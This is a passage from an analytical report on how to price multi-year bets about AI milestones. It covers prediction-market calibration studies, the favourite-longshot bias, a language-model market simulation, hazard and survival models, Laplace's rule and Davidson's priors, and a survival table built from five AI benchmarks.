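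### A simulated two-year market

In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, used language models to simulate the same market with a short and a long wait for the payout. Nobody has done this with a real market. Each simulated market had ten traders with $10,000 each, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Maresca told half of them that they had a high tolerance for risk and the other half that they had a medium one.

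The true chance of the event was either 5% or 95%, and each trader received 200 random draws as a private clue. They traded for ten rounds, then invested their remaining cash. In some markets the event was four days away, so other investments earned next to nothing. In others it was two years away, and traders could earn a safe 8% over the term or an expected 20% with some risk. Half the markets of each length paid interest on positions at the safe rate. This made four kinds of market, and Maresca ran 100 of each.

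| | 4 days, no interest | 2 years, no interest | 2 years, with interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Share of wealth in contracts at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 61.6% |
| Final spread | 1.3¢ | 2.7¢ | 2.3¢ |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the average error, and interest removed about 83% of this increase. The 0.72 points measure the size of the errors and don't show their direction, although Maresca calls them a bias. The increase is also small compared with the biases that theory predicts and real trades show. Antweiler's model, adapted to the experiment, predicted that an event with a 5% chance would trade at about 11.5¢, roughly 6 points too high. Lionel Page and Robert Clemen had found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points in real trades on the Intrade exchange for events more than 100 days away. In the simulation,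 the final error measured by the midpoint of the bid and ask rose by only 0.4 points, which could have been chance.

Maresca suggests that researchers may have overstated the problem, because some of the error in real markets may come from distant events being harder to predict. The simulation is good evidence on this point because all the traders got clues of the same quality whatever the wait, and Maresca knew the true probability, which nobody knows for a real event. It also shows that a long wait can drive most of the money out of a market without moving the price much.

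However, the design may have understated the effect on prices. Traders could invest elsewhere only after the last round, so they lost nothing by trading before then, and the wait cost them money only on contracts they still held at the end. Maresca also left out risk-averse traders because they rarely bought contracts in trial runs, but such people are part of the reason trading is thin in a real market. Ten copies of one model are also likely to reason more alike than ten people would.

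Simulated traders also never need cash during the two years for rent or for a better bet on election day, and they never forget about an old order. The sharp fall in their holdings is therefore more informative than the 0.72-point figure, because it depends only on a preference for better returns, which most human investors would share. When Maresca wrote in February 2026, no contract with a term of more than a year and a half had opened and settled since the exchanges began paying interest, so there was no real market to compare with the simulated ones.

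## How accurate have prices and forecasts been over months and years?

The record of real contracts is much longer than that of Maresca's simulations, and most of it shows the same kind of error. Low-priced events happen less often than their prices imply, and high-priced events happen more often. Economists call this the favourite-longshot bias, a term from the racetrack, where bets on outsiders lose more money than bets on favourites. The bias seems to grow with the time left until settlement. But the studies that measured it mostly used contracts far shorter than the longest AI bets, and very few of those contracts were about AI.

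### The bias on Intrade

In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) compared prices on the exchange Intrade with what later happened. They started with 1,883 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 and dropped those with hardly any trading, which left 1,787 markets with 512,612 transactions.

Half a million transactions provide much less evidence than half a million independent bets would, because many depend on the same or linked outcomes. A presidential election may produce tens of thousands of trades but has only one result, and if one nominee wins an Oscar, the others lose. Page and Clemen therefore put linked markets into 597 groups, drew ten prices at random from each group, and fitted a curve showing how often contracts at each price paid out. They repeated this 400 times with different random selections of groups to estimate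 the margin of error.

| Price | How often all contracts paid | How often political contracts paid |
|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| 80¢ | 87.4% | 92.8% |

Maresca's benchmark of 4.7 to 10.9 points for events more than 100 days away seems to come from the first row of these figures. If so, Maresca misread it. The 4.7 points are the gap at 20¢ for all markets over all time horizons, while 10.9% is the share of political contracts at 20¢ that paid out, so their gap is 9.1 points.

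When Page and Clemen separated prices more than 100 days from expiry from the rest, the bias was stronger in the distant group, for political and non-political markets alike. They also fitted a formula that connects the price p to the chance q:

p = δq^γ / (δq^γ + (1 − q)^γ).

If δ and γ are both 1, the price equals the chance. A γ below 1 pulls prices towards the middle. Their estimates were 0.94 for δ and, for γ, 0.88 minus 0.001 for each day left. Solving for q gives

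q = 1 / (1 + (δ(1 − p)/p)^(1/γ)),

which turns a price into a chance at any distance.

| Days left | Chance behind a 20¢ price | Chance behind an 80¢ price |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 84% |
| 100 | 15% | 86% |
| 200 | 12% | 89% |
| 365 | 7% | 94% |

The 7% in the last row is uncertain. Page and Clemen give the daily effect only as 0.001, and rounding alone means that the 7% could be anything from 2% to 13%. The formula also fails over longer periods. At 880 days γ reaches zero, so the price would no longer depend on the chance of the event. The formula therefore gives meaningless results for a three-year AI contract.

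Another problem is that almost everything Page and Clemen found about prices more than 100 days from expiry comes from sport and politics. They studied 1,064 sports markets, 302 political ones and 421 on everything else, such as company results and the Academy Awards. A contract on AI would belong in the last category, but the longest market there lasted 107 days.

They did find that low trading volume added no systematic bias, which is mildly reassuring for AI contracts. The price in a thin market may still be noisy, but it should be as likely to be too high as too low.

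### Who could have profited

Page and Clemen tested whether traders could profit from a predictable bias in prices. They looked for the bias in markets that opened before mid-January 2005, then tested two trading rules on later markets. Buying every contract above 50¢ and selling every contract below it would have returned 9.55% on average. A more detailed rule, which followed the shape of the curve from the earlier markets, would have returned 5.25%. The simple bias had persisted, but the finer details of the curve were probably noise.

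Those returns don't account for the time the money is tied up. At a discount rate of 10%, the detailed rule's gain falls to 2.47%, and at 15% it disappears. The simple rule's gain disappears at 25%. So only patient people with few better uses for their money could have profited, which excludes most good traders. Someone who makes 2% on each of five trades a year earns a little over 10%, and would have to give that up to hold one contract for the year.

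Intrade paid interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias persisted. Page and Clemen suggested that too few traders qualified, or that traders wanted a return much higher than a bank's rate. Kalshi pays interest on balances of $250 or more, so the first explanation is weaker there, but the second still applies.

### Newer and larger samples

Kalshi and Polymarket have since produced far more data. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Nam Anh Le used 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts to measure how calibration varies with the subject, the time left and the size of the trade. Le converted prices to odds, so that 20¢ became 1 to 4 in favour, or 0.25, and estimated the power to which the odds should be raised to match how often events happened. A separate adjustment accounted for any general tilt towards Yes or No. A power of 1 means the prices were calibrated, and a higher power means they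 were too close to 50%.

Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the power was 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before closing. It differed widely between subjects, as the Kalshi results show. The figures in the last two columns use the power but not the adjustment for tilt.

| Subject | Power, last hour | Power, over a month | 20¢ becomes | 70¢ becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
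| Politics | 1.34 | 1.73 | 8% | 81% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.74 | 8% | 81% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.37 | 13% | 76% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.36 | 13% | 76% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.20 | 16% | 73% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.96 | 21% | 69% |

*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also reports that calibration in sports markets changes systematically as contracts approach expiry.

The table has no row for AI or technology, and it isn't clear which row to use instead. An AGI announcement is a corporate publicity event, so the entertainment row might apply, where no correction is needed. But it also attracts committed believers and sceptics, as an election does. Le suggests that partisans betting against each other keep political prices near 50%, and found that large political trades on Kalshi were further from the truth than small ones. If AI attracts similar bettors, a large order is not evidence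 that a price is accurate.

Le also found that the pattern in five subjects predicted a sixth poorly. About half of the variation between the measured powers was estimation error, so even the differences between the rows are less certain than they look.

In *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025), buyers of Kalshi contracts priced at 10¢ or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of contracts above 50¢ made small gains. The paper uses 313,972 prices from 2021 to April 2025, counting both sides of each trade. It includes only contracts that had been open for at least a day, had at least $1,000 of trading and ended with a spread of no more than 20¢.

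A small pricing error can cause a large percentage loss on a cheap contract. If a 5¢ contract wins 2% of the time, the price is off by three percentage points, but buyers lose 60% of their money on average. Fees add to that loss. Kalshi's formula charged each side 34¢ on a hundred contracts at 5¢, which is almost 7% of the buyer's $5 but less than 0.4% of the other side's $95.

All these prices came from the last ten days before closing, a period in which interest at 4% a year comes to about a tenth of a percent. Lost interest therefore can't explain a 60% loss. Bürgi and colleagues point to over-optimism among the people who post offers, and to the still worse prices accepted by the people who take them. Kalshi's minimum price of 1¢ may also contribute. Paying interest on locked-up money won't remove this part of the bias.

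On Polymarket, the size of the favorite–longshot bias depends on how a researcher takes the average. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analysed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026 and calculated what each purchase would have earned if held until settlement.

| What counts equally | Return below 10¢ | Return at 90¢ or more |
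|---|---|---|
| Every contract | −6.3% | +0.28% |
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.83% |
| Every event | +4.1% | +0.39% |

An event is a group of related contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Cheap contracts did worst in events with many contracts and in those with the most money bet on longshots, so giving every event the same weight turns the loss into a gain. The 19.3% loss is also uncertain, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. A bettor looking at one AGI contract can't tell which of the three averages applies.

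However, the full range of prices also shows a bias. With every contract counted equally, returns were negative over most of the lower half and positive over the upper half. Losses were largest around 20¢ to 25¢, close to Kalshi's April quote for an OpenAI announcement before 2028.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also found that longshot losses were no smaller in the linked groups where Polymarket returns cash early, which is a reason to doubt that locked-up money is their main cause.

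### How far ahead the studies looked

An analysis in Asterisk (2026) compared prices on Kalshi and Polymarket 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. It covered 6,797 markets, selected from about 194,000 by removing sport, crypto prices, celebrities and other subjects the author considered useless. He used to be chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has reasons to find fault with betting exchanges.

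In the Asterisk data, markets with more trading were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days, as about a quarter of them did. Shorter markets showed no significant relationship between trading and accuracy. This seems to conflict with the Intrade result that volume made no difference, but Page and Clemen tested for systematic bias, while the Asterisk scores also count random error, which more trading should reduce. The Asterisk result is a reason to put less trust in the price of an AGI contract with $855 of open interest.

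He warns that accuracy is hard to compare across markets because some questions are harder than others. One of his measures, the Brier score, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfectly calibrated forecaster scores 0.25 on average on questions with a 50% chance and about 0.05 on questions with a 5% chance. Lower is better, so the forecaster looks about five times as good on the second set, despite being perfectly calibrated on both. Markets that run for years probably ask different questions from markets that run for a week, so a difference in their scores may not show how time affects accuracy.

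Election markets have beaten polls over long horizons, but *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that this result doesn't rule out bias at very low and very high prices.

None of these studies covers a wait of five years.

| Study | Longest wait it could include | How it treats waits of over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Page and Clemen | 649 days | no separate result |
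| *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* | about 4½ years | combined with everything over a month |
| Bürgi and colleagues | 10 days | none |
| Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe | about 3 years and 4 months | returns not adjusted for the wait |
| Asterisk | 90 days | none |

Page and Clemen's markets lasted 205 days on average. Some ran for more than a year, but none ran for two. The two large collections of trades may include contracts of two or three years, but the published results don't separate them. Even the trades made "over a month" before closing may mostly have been made only a few months before. Half of Kalshi's large political trades took place within nine days of closing, and half of its single-contract political trades within 36 days. The studies offer some relevant evidence from other subjects for a one-year AI bet, very little for a two-year bet, and none for a five-year bet.

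Future studies of longer contracts would also need to group prices by the time left until the deadline, rather than the time until the contract closes. Grouping by time until closing works for elections, which have fixed dates, but can mislead when a contract closes as soon as its event happens, as contracts on AI milestones do. Suppose 100 contracts each pay if a milestone is reached within five years. All of them open at 20¢, which is exactly right, and the 20 successes arrive at a steady four a year. Only 12 of the successes take more than two years, so a researcher who looks at opening prices more than two years before closing will find 80 failures and 12 successes. That is a success rate of 13%, which makes the opening price seem 7 points too high.

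### The record on AI, and medians that move

Polymarket's technology category is the nearest thing to a calibration record for AI contracts. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted 3,656 settled contracts in it. Purchases below 10¢ lost 21% when contracts were weighted equally and 19% when dollars were, though the 19% loss could be due to chance. A 20% loss means that a 5¢ contract was worth 4¢. Purchases at 90¢ or more gained about 0.8% under either weighting. The category covers far more than AI milestones, and about a tenth of the money spent in it went to contracts that had not settled by March 2026. Those are presumably the longest ones, so the results leave out many of the contracts that would be most useful here.

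Most contracts specifically about AI have been bets on which company will have the best model on a given date. An Asterisk article counts dozens of them, with $25 million of trading, and describes them as too poor to help anyone make a decision. Some of Kalshi's settle within a week, and success at predicting next week's leaderboard is little evidence that traders can predict AGI in 2030.

The Asterisk article credits Metaculus with thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, though its author used to work there. He couldn't compare Metaculus with the real-money exchanges because they had too few questions in common. Metaculus's AGI questions won't add to its record until they resolve, and each will then add only one result.

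About three years ahead, Metaculus gave a chance of about 8% to the AI Olympiad gold medal that Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over, and it happened. One surprise proves little about calibration, but raising the odds to Le's average power of 1.32 would have cut the forecast to 4% and made it worse. Metaculus has no buyers and sellers, so there was less reason to apply this correction. Kalshi had a similar miss in 2021, when a contract on German COVID cases stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, then paid Yes. A correction based on the favourite-longshot bias always lowers small probabilities, which is risky in a field where one development can change many outcomes at once.

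The median date in AGI forecasts, the date by which forecasters see an even chance of AGI, can move by several years even if nobody has made a mistake or changed their mind. So a move like this doesn't by itself show that the earlier forecast was wrong, though people often judge forecasts this way before the outcome is known.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a constant hazard rate of 10% a year. The median arrival date is then always about 6.6 years away. At the start of 2027, it is in the middle of 2033. If AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, the median moves to the middle of 2034, although the forecaster has learned only that a year has passed. The forecaster will keep moving the date back by a year every year until AGI arrives.

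The chance of AGI by a fixed deadline behaves differently, because a sound forecast of it should not rise or fall on average. The same forecaster starts with a 52% chance of AGI before 2034, including a 10% chance that it arrives in the first year. If it arrives that year, the forecast rises to 100%. If it doesn't, the forecast falls to 47%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average about 52%. A fall to 47% does not by itself show that the original forecast was too high, because it was the more likely result from the start.

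News also moves forecasts, and a rough test can indicate whether they move too much. If a forecast properly reflects the evidence, the squares of its changes up to settlement should add up, on average, to p(1 − p), where p is the opening probability. For a forecast that opens at 50%, the total is 0.25, equivalent to 25 moves of 10 points. Kalshi's price for any company announcing AGI before 2030 rose from 57% in late March 2026 to 71% in early June. The square of that change is about 0.02, or 8% of the expected total for a forecast that opens at 57%. The rise took about 5% of the time to the deadline, so the price moved somewhat quickly, but not suspiciously so. A forecast that moved in the same direction after every update, or swung between 20% and 80% every month, would be much stronger evidence of error.

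### How much to correct a multi-year price

The studies find that prices are usually too close to 50%, so any correction should move them further away. The size of the correction differs between studies, and none of them has tested one on AI milestones. Applying Le's average power for waits of over a month, and then the higher one for politics, gives a rough idea of how much a correction could matter.

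| Kalshi contract | Quote | Power of 1.32 | Power of 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2028 (April 2026) | 26% | 20% | 14% |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 (April 2026) | 44% | 42% | 40% |
| Any company announces AGI before 2030 (June 2026) | 71% | 77% | 82% |

The correction hardly matters near 50%. The average power moves the 44% quote by two points, which is less than that contract's 5¢ spread. The correction matters more for the 26% and 71% quotes.

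A contract with several years to run may need a larger correction than 1.32. The bias grew with time on Intrade and in Le's data, and the average for waits of over a month includes many that were only slightly longer. There are also reasons to correct less. Kalshi's interest on positions should have reduced the part of the bias that comes from waiting, Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in early 2025 than in the year before, and entertainment contracts needed no correction. The politics figure seems too strong to use without some evidence that AI contracts behave like election contracts. A range from the raw price to the 1.32 correction is easier to defend, though the right answer for a five-year contract could be outside it.

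Adding a separate correction for the wait would count it twice, because Le compared unadjusted prices with outcomes, so the powers already include whatever effect the wait had. For example, dividing the 71% quote by the discount factor of 0.872 for three and a half years gives 81%, and applying the power of 1.32 then raises that to 88%.

Suppose two people base a private bet on the April quote for OpenAI and 2028, and the believer stakes $100. The sceptic should stake $285 at the quoted 26%, or about $400 at the corrected 20%. The sceptic will prefer the smaller stake and the believer the larger, and the data can't show that either is being unreasonable.

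## Can an AI milestone be given a life table?

Ann and Ben's bet runs to the end of 2033, but the last deadline on Kalshi's OpenAI ladder is the end of 2029. An actuary estimating the chance that a 40-year-old will reach 47 has no such gap, because a life table has a row for every age. Anyone can write out the same kind of table for an AI milestone, with a row for every year, but it is hard to find yearly rates that are justified.

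### Survival and hazard

Let S(t) be the chance that a milestone has still not happened after t years. In a life table, this is the share of newborns still alive. Let h₁ be the chance that the milestone happens in the first year, h₂ the chance that it happens in the second year if it didn't happen in the first, and so on. Then

S(t) = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₜ),

and the chance that the milestone happens within t years is 1 − S(t). In the earlier example of a 10% chance each year, S(7) is 0.9⁷, or 48%, which is where the 52% chance of AGI before 2034 came from.

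Statisticians often use a continuous hazard instead, a rate that can change from moment to moment. Integrating this rate up to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t). *survAIval* (2023), a paper that applies survival analysis to AI systems, defines H(t) as −ln S(t), so S(t) = e^(−H(t)). If the hazard is constant, S(t) halves at regular intervals, as in radioactive decay.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested a constant-hazard model on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. He measured each task's length by the time a person would need for it. If every extra minute carries the same risk of a mistake that makes the task fail, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes (60 × ln 0.8/ln 0.5).

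### Extending a price ladder past its last deadline

In June 2026, price-aggregation sites listed Kalshi's OpenAI contracts at 29% for an announcement of AGI before 2028 and 45% for one before 2030. Survival, the chance that no announcement has been made, therefore falls from 71% to 55% over 2028 and 2029. The chance of an announcement in those two years, given none earlier, is 16/71, or 22.5%, which is equivalent to a constant annual rate of 1 − √(55/71), or 12%. If that rate holds for another four years, survival at the end of 2033 is 0.55 × 0.88⁴, or 33%, and the chance of an announcement by then is 67%.

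The result depends on the two June quotes, which are uncertain. If the true figures were 27% and 47%, the same method would give 72%, and if they were 31% and 43%, it would give 61%. Solflare's April quotes, which implied about 13% a year, lead to 68%, close to the result from the June quotes.

The bigger assumption is that 2030–33 will resemble 2028–29. The ladder gives some reason to doubt this, because with the nearest deadline at about 5%, the June prices imply a 25% chance for 2027 (24/95), twice the yearly rate for 2028–29. One way to extend that decline is to fit a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the timescale and a κ below 1 means a falling hazard. Fitting the curve to the 29% and 45% quotes, with time measured from mid-June, gives a κ of about 0.67.

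| What happens after 2029 | Chance of an announcement by the end of 2033 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI never announces AGI if it hasn't by then | 45% |
| The yearly chance falls to 10%, 8%, 6% and 4% | 59% |
| The hazard follows the Weibull curve | 63% |
| The yearly chance stays at 12% | 67% |
| The yearly chance is the average for the whole ladder, 15.5% | 72% |
| The yearly chance rises to 14%, 16%, 18% and 20% | 74% |
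| The yearly chance doubles to 24% | 82% |

Better systems would raise the hazard rate, but uncertainty about the rate is a reason to expect it to fall. Suppose OpenAI is equally likely to be keen to declare AGI, with a 30% chance of doing so each year, or reluctant, with a 3% chance. The chance of an announcement in the first year is 16.5%. After four years without an announcement, OpenAI is probably reluctant, and the chance for the fifth year is only 8.8%, even though the company has not changed.

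*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about Ord's data. Later analyses, including one by Ord, found that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would produce the same curve. Which explanation is right matters less for pricing a bet than for studying agents, because the rate to use for later years is lower either way.

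### Where a life table gets its authority

People trust the 0.3% death rate for men aged 40 because actuaries have counted many deaths, one 40-year-old man is a fair guide to another, and death rates change slowly. An event that has never happened has no past cases to count. AI researchers have been trying to build general intelligence since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so by the end of 2026 they will have gone 70 years without AGI (if nobody accepts the claims made in September). If the chance of reaching AGI were a constant 4.2% each year, there would still be a 5% chance of 70 years without it. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore consistent with any yearly chance from zero to 4.2%, or zero to 26% over the seven years of Ann and Ben's bet.

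Conditions in AI also change quickly. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes benchmarks that used to guide research for years and now last for months. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests AI on unfamiliar games, every frontier model scored below 1% at the launch in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Less than six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% on the standard setup. An actuary would worry about projecting from even seventy years of death rates if they ended with a change that abrupt.

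That leaves the similar lives, which a forecaster has to borrow from other events, and most of the disagreement is about which ones.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer treats every possible daily chance, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start and then updates on the record. The result is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After n years without an event, the chance that it happens next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance that it happens within the next m years is

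m/(n + m + 1).

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), applied this to AGI. After 64 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 16, by the end of 2036, was 16/81, or 20%. For Ann and Ben, there are 70 years of failure and 7 years to go, so the chance is 7/78, or 9%, and the fair odds are about 10 to 1 against.

The answer Laplace's rule gives depends on the unit of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquake for ten years and want the chance of one in the next ten. The one who counts in decades gets 1/3, and the one who counts in years gets 10/21, or 48%. As the unit shrinks, the answer approaches 50%. Sevilla and Erdil recommend using that limit, so that the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, is 1/(1 + t/T).

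The correction raises the AGI estimate only from 9.0% to 9.1%, because the record is long. It is larger for an OpenAI announcement. Counting from 2018, when the company published a charter defining AGI, by the end of 2026 eight years will have passed without an announcement. Laplace's rule gives 44% for the following seven years, and the corrected rule gives 47%. Because the record is so short, both figures come mostly from the rule's starting assumption.

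That assumption is the problem. Before any evidence, the rule gives the event a 50% chance of happening in its first year. Someone using it in 1956 would have put the chance of AGI within ten years at 91%. In a later post, *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, Davidson points out that it would also have given the Gherkin, a London office tower finished in 2003, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. In both cases, observers knew enough to give lower odds, but the rule ignores that knowledge. The overestimate shrinks as the years pass but never quite disappears.

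### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50% with a first-year chance taken from comparable cases. If that chance is 1/N, the formula becomes

m/(N + n + m − 1),

and N = 2 gives back Laplace's rule. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16/379, or 4%, when Davidson wrote. The choice of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within the first 299 years.

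Past failure also lowers the estimate less when the starting chance is low. Under Laplace's rule, 70 years without AGI cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72. Starting from 1/300, they cut it only to 1/370. The size of the drop also depends on an input Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, which the formula above sets to 1. With that setting, a century of failure cuts a starting chance of 1/100 to 1/200. With 0.1 virtual successes, the chance would fall to 1/1,100, and with 10 it would fall only to 1/110. Davidson found the 1/1,100 drop too large and the 1/110 drop too small.

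To choose N, he looked at four comparison classes. The last column below applies his formula to 2027–33, counting from 1956.

| Comparison class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI in 2027–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 5.6% |
| Ambitious goals of scientific fields, cautious reading | 1/300 | 1.9% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 4.0% |
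| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 3.4% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 2.8% |

Davidson listed 11 scientific goals that were achieved, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so his cautious reading allows only a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of effort. The limit from transformative technologies assumes only two such events in history. The mathematical conjectures have the best data, from a survey of how long they took to settle, but Davidson considers them the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI. Comparison classes usually involve this trade-off between good data and relevance. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak.

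He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central figure of 1/300. The starting year also matters, but much less when the first-year chance is low.

| Counting from | Laplace's rule (1/2) | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain became affordable | 21% | 5.3% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| 1956, the start of AI research | 9.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
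| 1945, the first digital computer | 7.9% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 1650, early attempts to reduce reasoning to symbols | 1.8% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

These chances, again for 2027–33, range from 0.5% to 21%, or from about 200 to 1 against to less than 4 to 1 against. Two people could both follow the method honestly and still disagree widely about the fair odds for a bet.

The growth bets are also sensitive to the start date. Karnofsky's base rate of zero couldn't produce any odds, but Laplace's rule can. For Barnett and Sanders's bet on a year of explosive growth between 2023 and 2042, counting from the start of AI research gives 20/87, or 23%, which is close to the 20% their odds imply. Counting from 1800, around the Industrial Revolution, gives 20/243, or 8%. Someone who expects explosive growth will say that only the years with AI research count, while a sceptic will say that economies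 have been failing to grow by 30% for much longer than that.

Davidson also questioned whether a calendar year is the right unit. If success depends on effort, a year with twice as many researchers or far more computing power should count for more. Counting growth in the total number of researcher-years raised his estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%, and counting growth in computing power raised it to 15%. His final figure of 8% is a weighted average of the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. Other inputs he thought plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He says he set the weights by intuition.

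### The case against, and the reply

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) is a visual guide to Davidson's model. A critic commenting on the LessWrong copy objected that a "first trial" of AGI is not clearly defined, so nobody can give it a sensible probability, let alone one that governs every later trial, and called the method "useless" rather than semi-informative. The objection matters because Davidson found that this probability affects the answer more than any other input.

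Davidson doesn't need to identify a first trial, because he can start from the chance of success over a longer period, such as a 10% chance of AGI in the first 20 years of effort. Dividing those years into months then changes both the number of trials and the chance for each, and the two changes cancel. But he can't explain why the figure should be 10% and not 2%. He says readers could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more, which is a wide range for a figure that will set the odds.

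A commenter on Davidson's later post objected instead that technology improves, so each year's attempt should have a better chance than the last. Counting effort rather than years partly addresses this. Davidson also tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early decades, but later agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two, because by then only one step might remain.

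A more damaging problem is that the method, by design, accounts for the fact that nobody has built AGI but not for how close anyone has come. In 2021 Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By late 2026 it probably makes them too low. A forecaster who uses only the base rate has to give the same estimate whether the best model scores 0.4% or 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which is hard to defend to someone on the other side of a bet.

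Adding the missing evidence doesn't produce a life table either. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra compared the growth of computing power with estimates of what a brain uses, and arrived at a median date for AGI of around 2050. Davidson's 2023 model added the feedback from AI systems speeding up AI research. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the new inputs, especially how much research AI can automate, are just as uncertain and dominate the result. Nobody has systematically replicated either model.

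### A life table for five benchmarks

Benchmarks look more promising, because some have already "died". The table below is the report's own arithmetic, not a published result. It follows five well-known benchmarks from launch until a model first scored 90% on the standard setup. FrontierMath Tier 4 (advanced mathematics), SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) and ARC-AGI-3 were mentioned earlier. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, and Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level questions from many subjects.

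| Benchmark | Launch | Last date counted | Months | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | December 2026 | 9 | alive |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 14 | reached 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | July 2026 | 16 | reached 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026 | 18 | withdrawn |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | December 2026 | 23 | alive (assumed) |

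Several entries involve a judgement. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, but this matched earlier top scores, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, so another model may have reached the threshold sooner. SWE-bench Verified leaves the table on the date OpenAI called for its retirement over faulty tests. ARC-AGI-3 counts as alive because a newer OpenAI model reached 100% only with a special setup, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

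Averaging the two completed lives gives 15 months, which is too short because it leaves out the benchmarks that have lasted longer. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, counts each case for as long as anyone has watched it. At each death, it multiplies the surviving share by the fraction of cases still under observation that survive.

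FrontierMath Tier 4 fell at 14 months. Four benchmarks were under observation at that age, not counting ARC-AGI-3, which had only reached nine months, so the estimated share surviving is 3/4. ARC-AGI-2 fell at 16 months, when three were under observation, which lowers the estimate to 3/4 × 2/3, or 50%. SWE-bench Verified then leaves observation without lowering the estimate, which stays at 50% until the record ends at 23 months. The median life is therefore 16 months.

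Treating withdrawal this way assumes that SWE-bench Verified had the same prospects as the benchmarks that stayed. A bettor may prefer to count withdrawal as a separate outcome, since it could mean a refund. SWE-bench Verified was one of two remaining benchmarks when it was withdrawn, so half of the surviving 50% moves to that outcome. The estimate at 18 months is then a 50% chance that a model has reached 90%, a 25% chance that the benchmark has gone out of use first, and a 25% chance of neither.

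The Kaplan–Meier estimate is too imprecise to justify offering even money that a benchmark launched in January 2027 will reach 90% within 18 months. The standard formula for the estimate's error gives a margin of 49 percentage points either way, so the fair chance could be anything from 1% to 99%.

Small changes in the entries also change the survival estimates. If the special setup counted, ARC-AGI-3 would count as a death at six months, and survival at 16 months would be 40%. If some model had reached 90% on Humanity's Last Exam at 20 months, survival would drop from 50% to zero, because no other benchmark would be left.

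The 90% threshold is arbitrary too, and it means something different on each test. ARC-AGI-3 scores a level by dividing the number of moves a capable human needed by the number the AI needed, then squaring the result. A model that solved every level but took 26% more moves than the human would score 63%. To reach 90%, it could take only about 5% more moves.

More data of the same kind wouldn't remove the selection bias. These five benchmarks are famous partly because models beat them quickly or because people expected them to be hard to beat. They also aren't independent, since models from the same few companies took all the tests, and one improvement can let models beat several benchmarks at once. Benchmark designers also react to progress. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* reports the advice of Ofir Press, who created SWE-bench, to write questions so hard that a model three times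 as good as today's would still score zero. A benchmark built that way should last longer than earlier ones.

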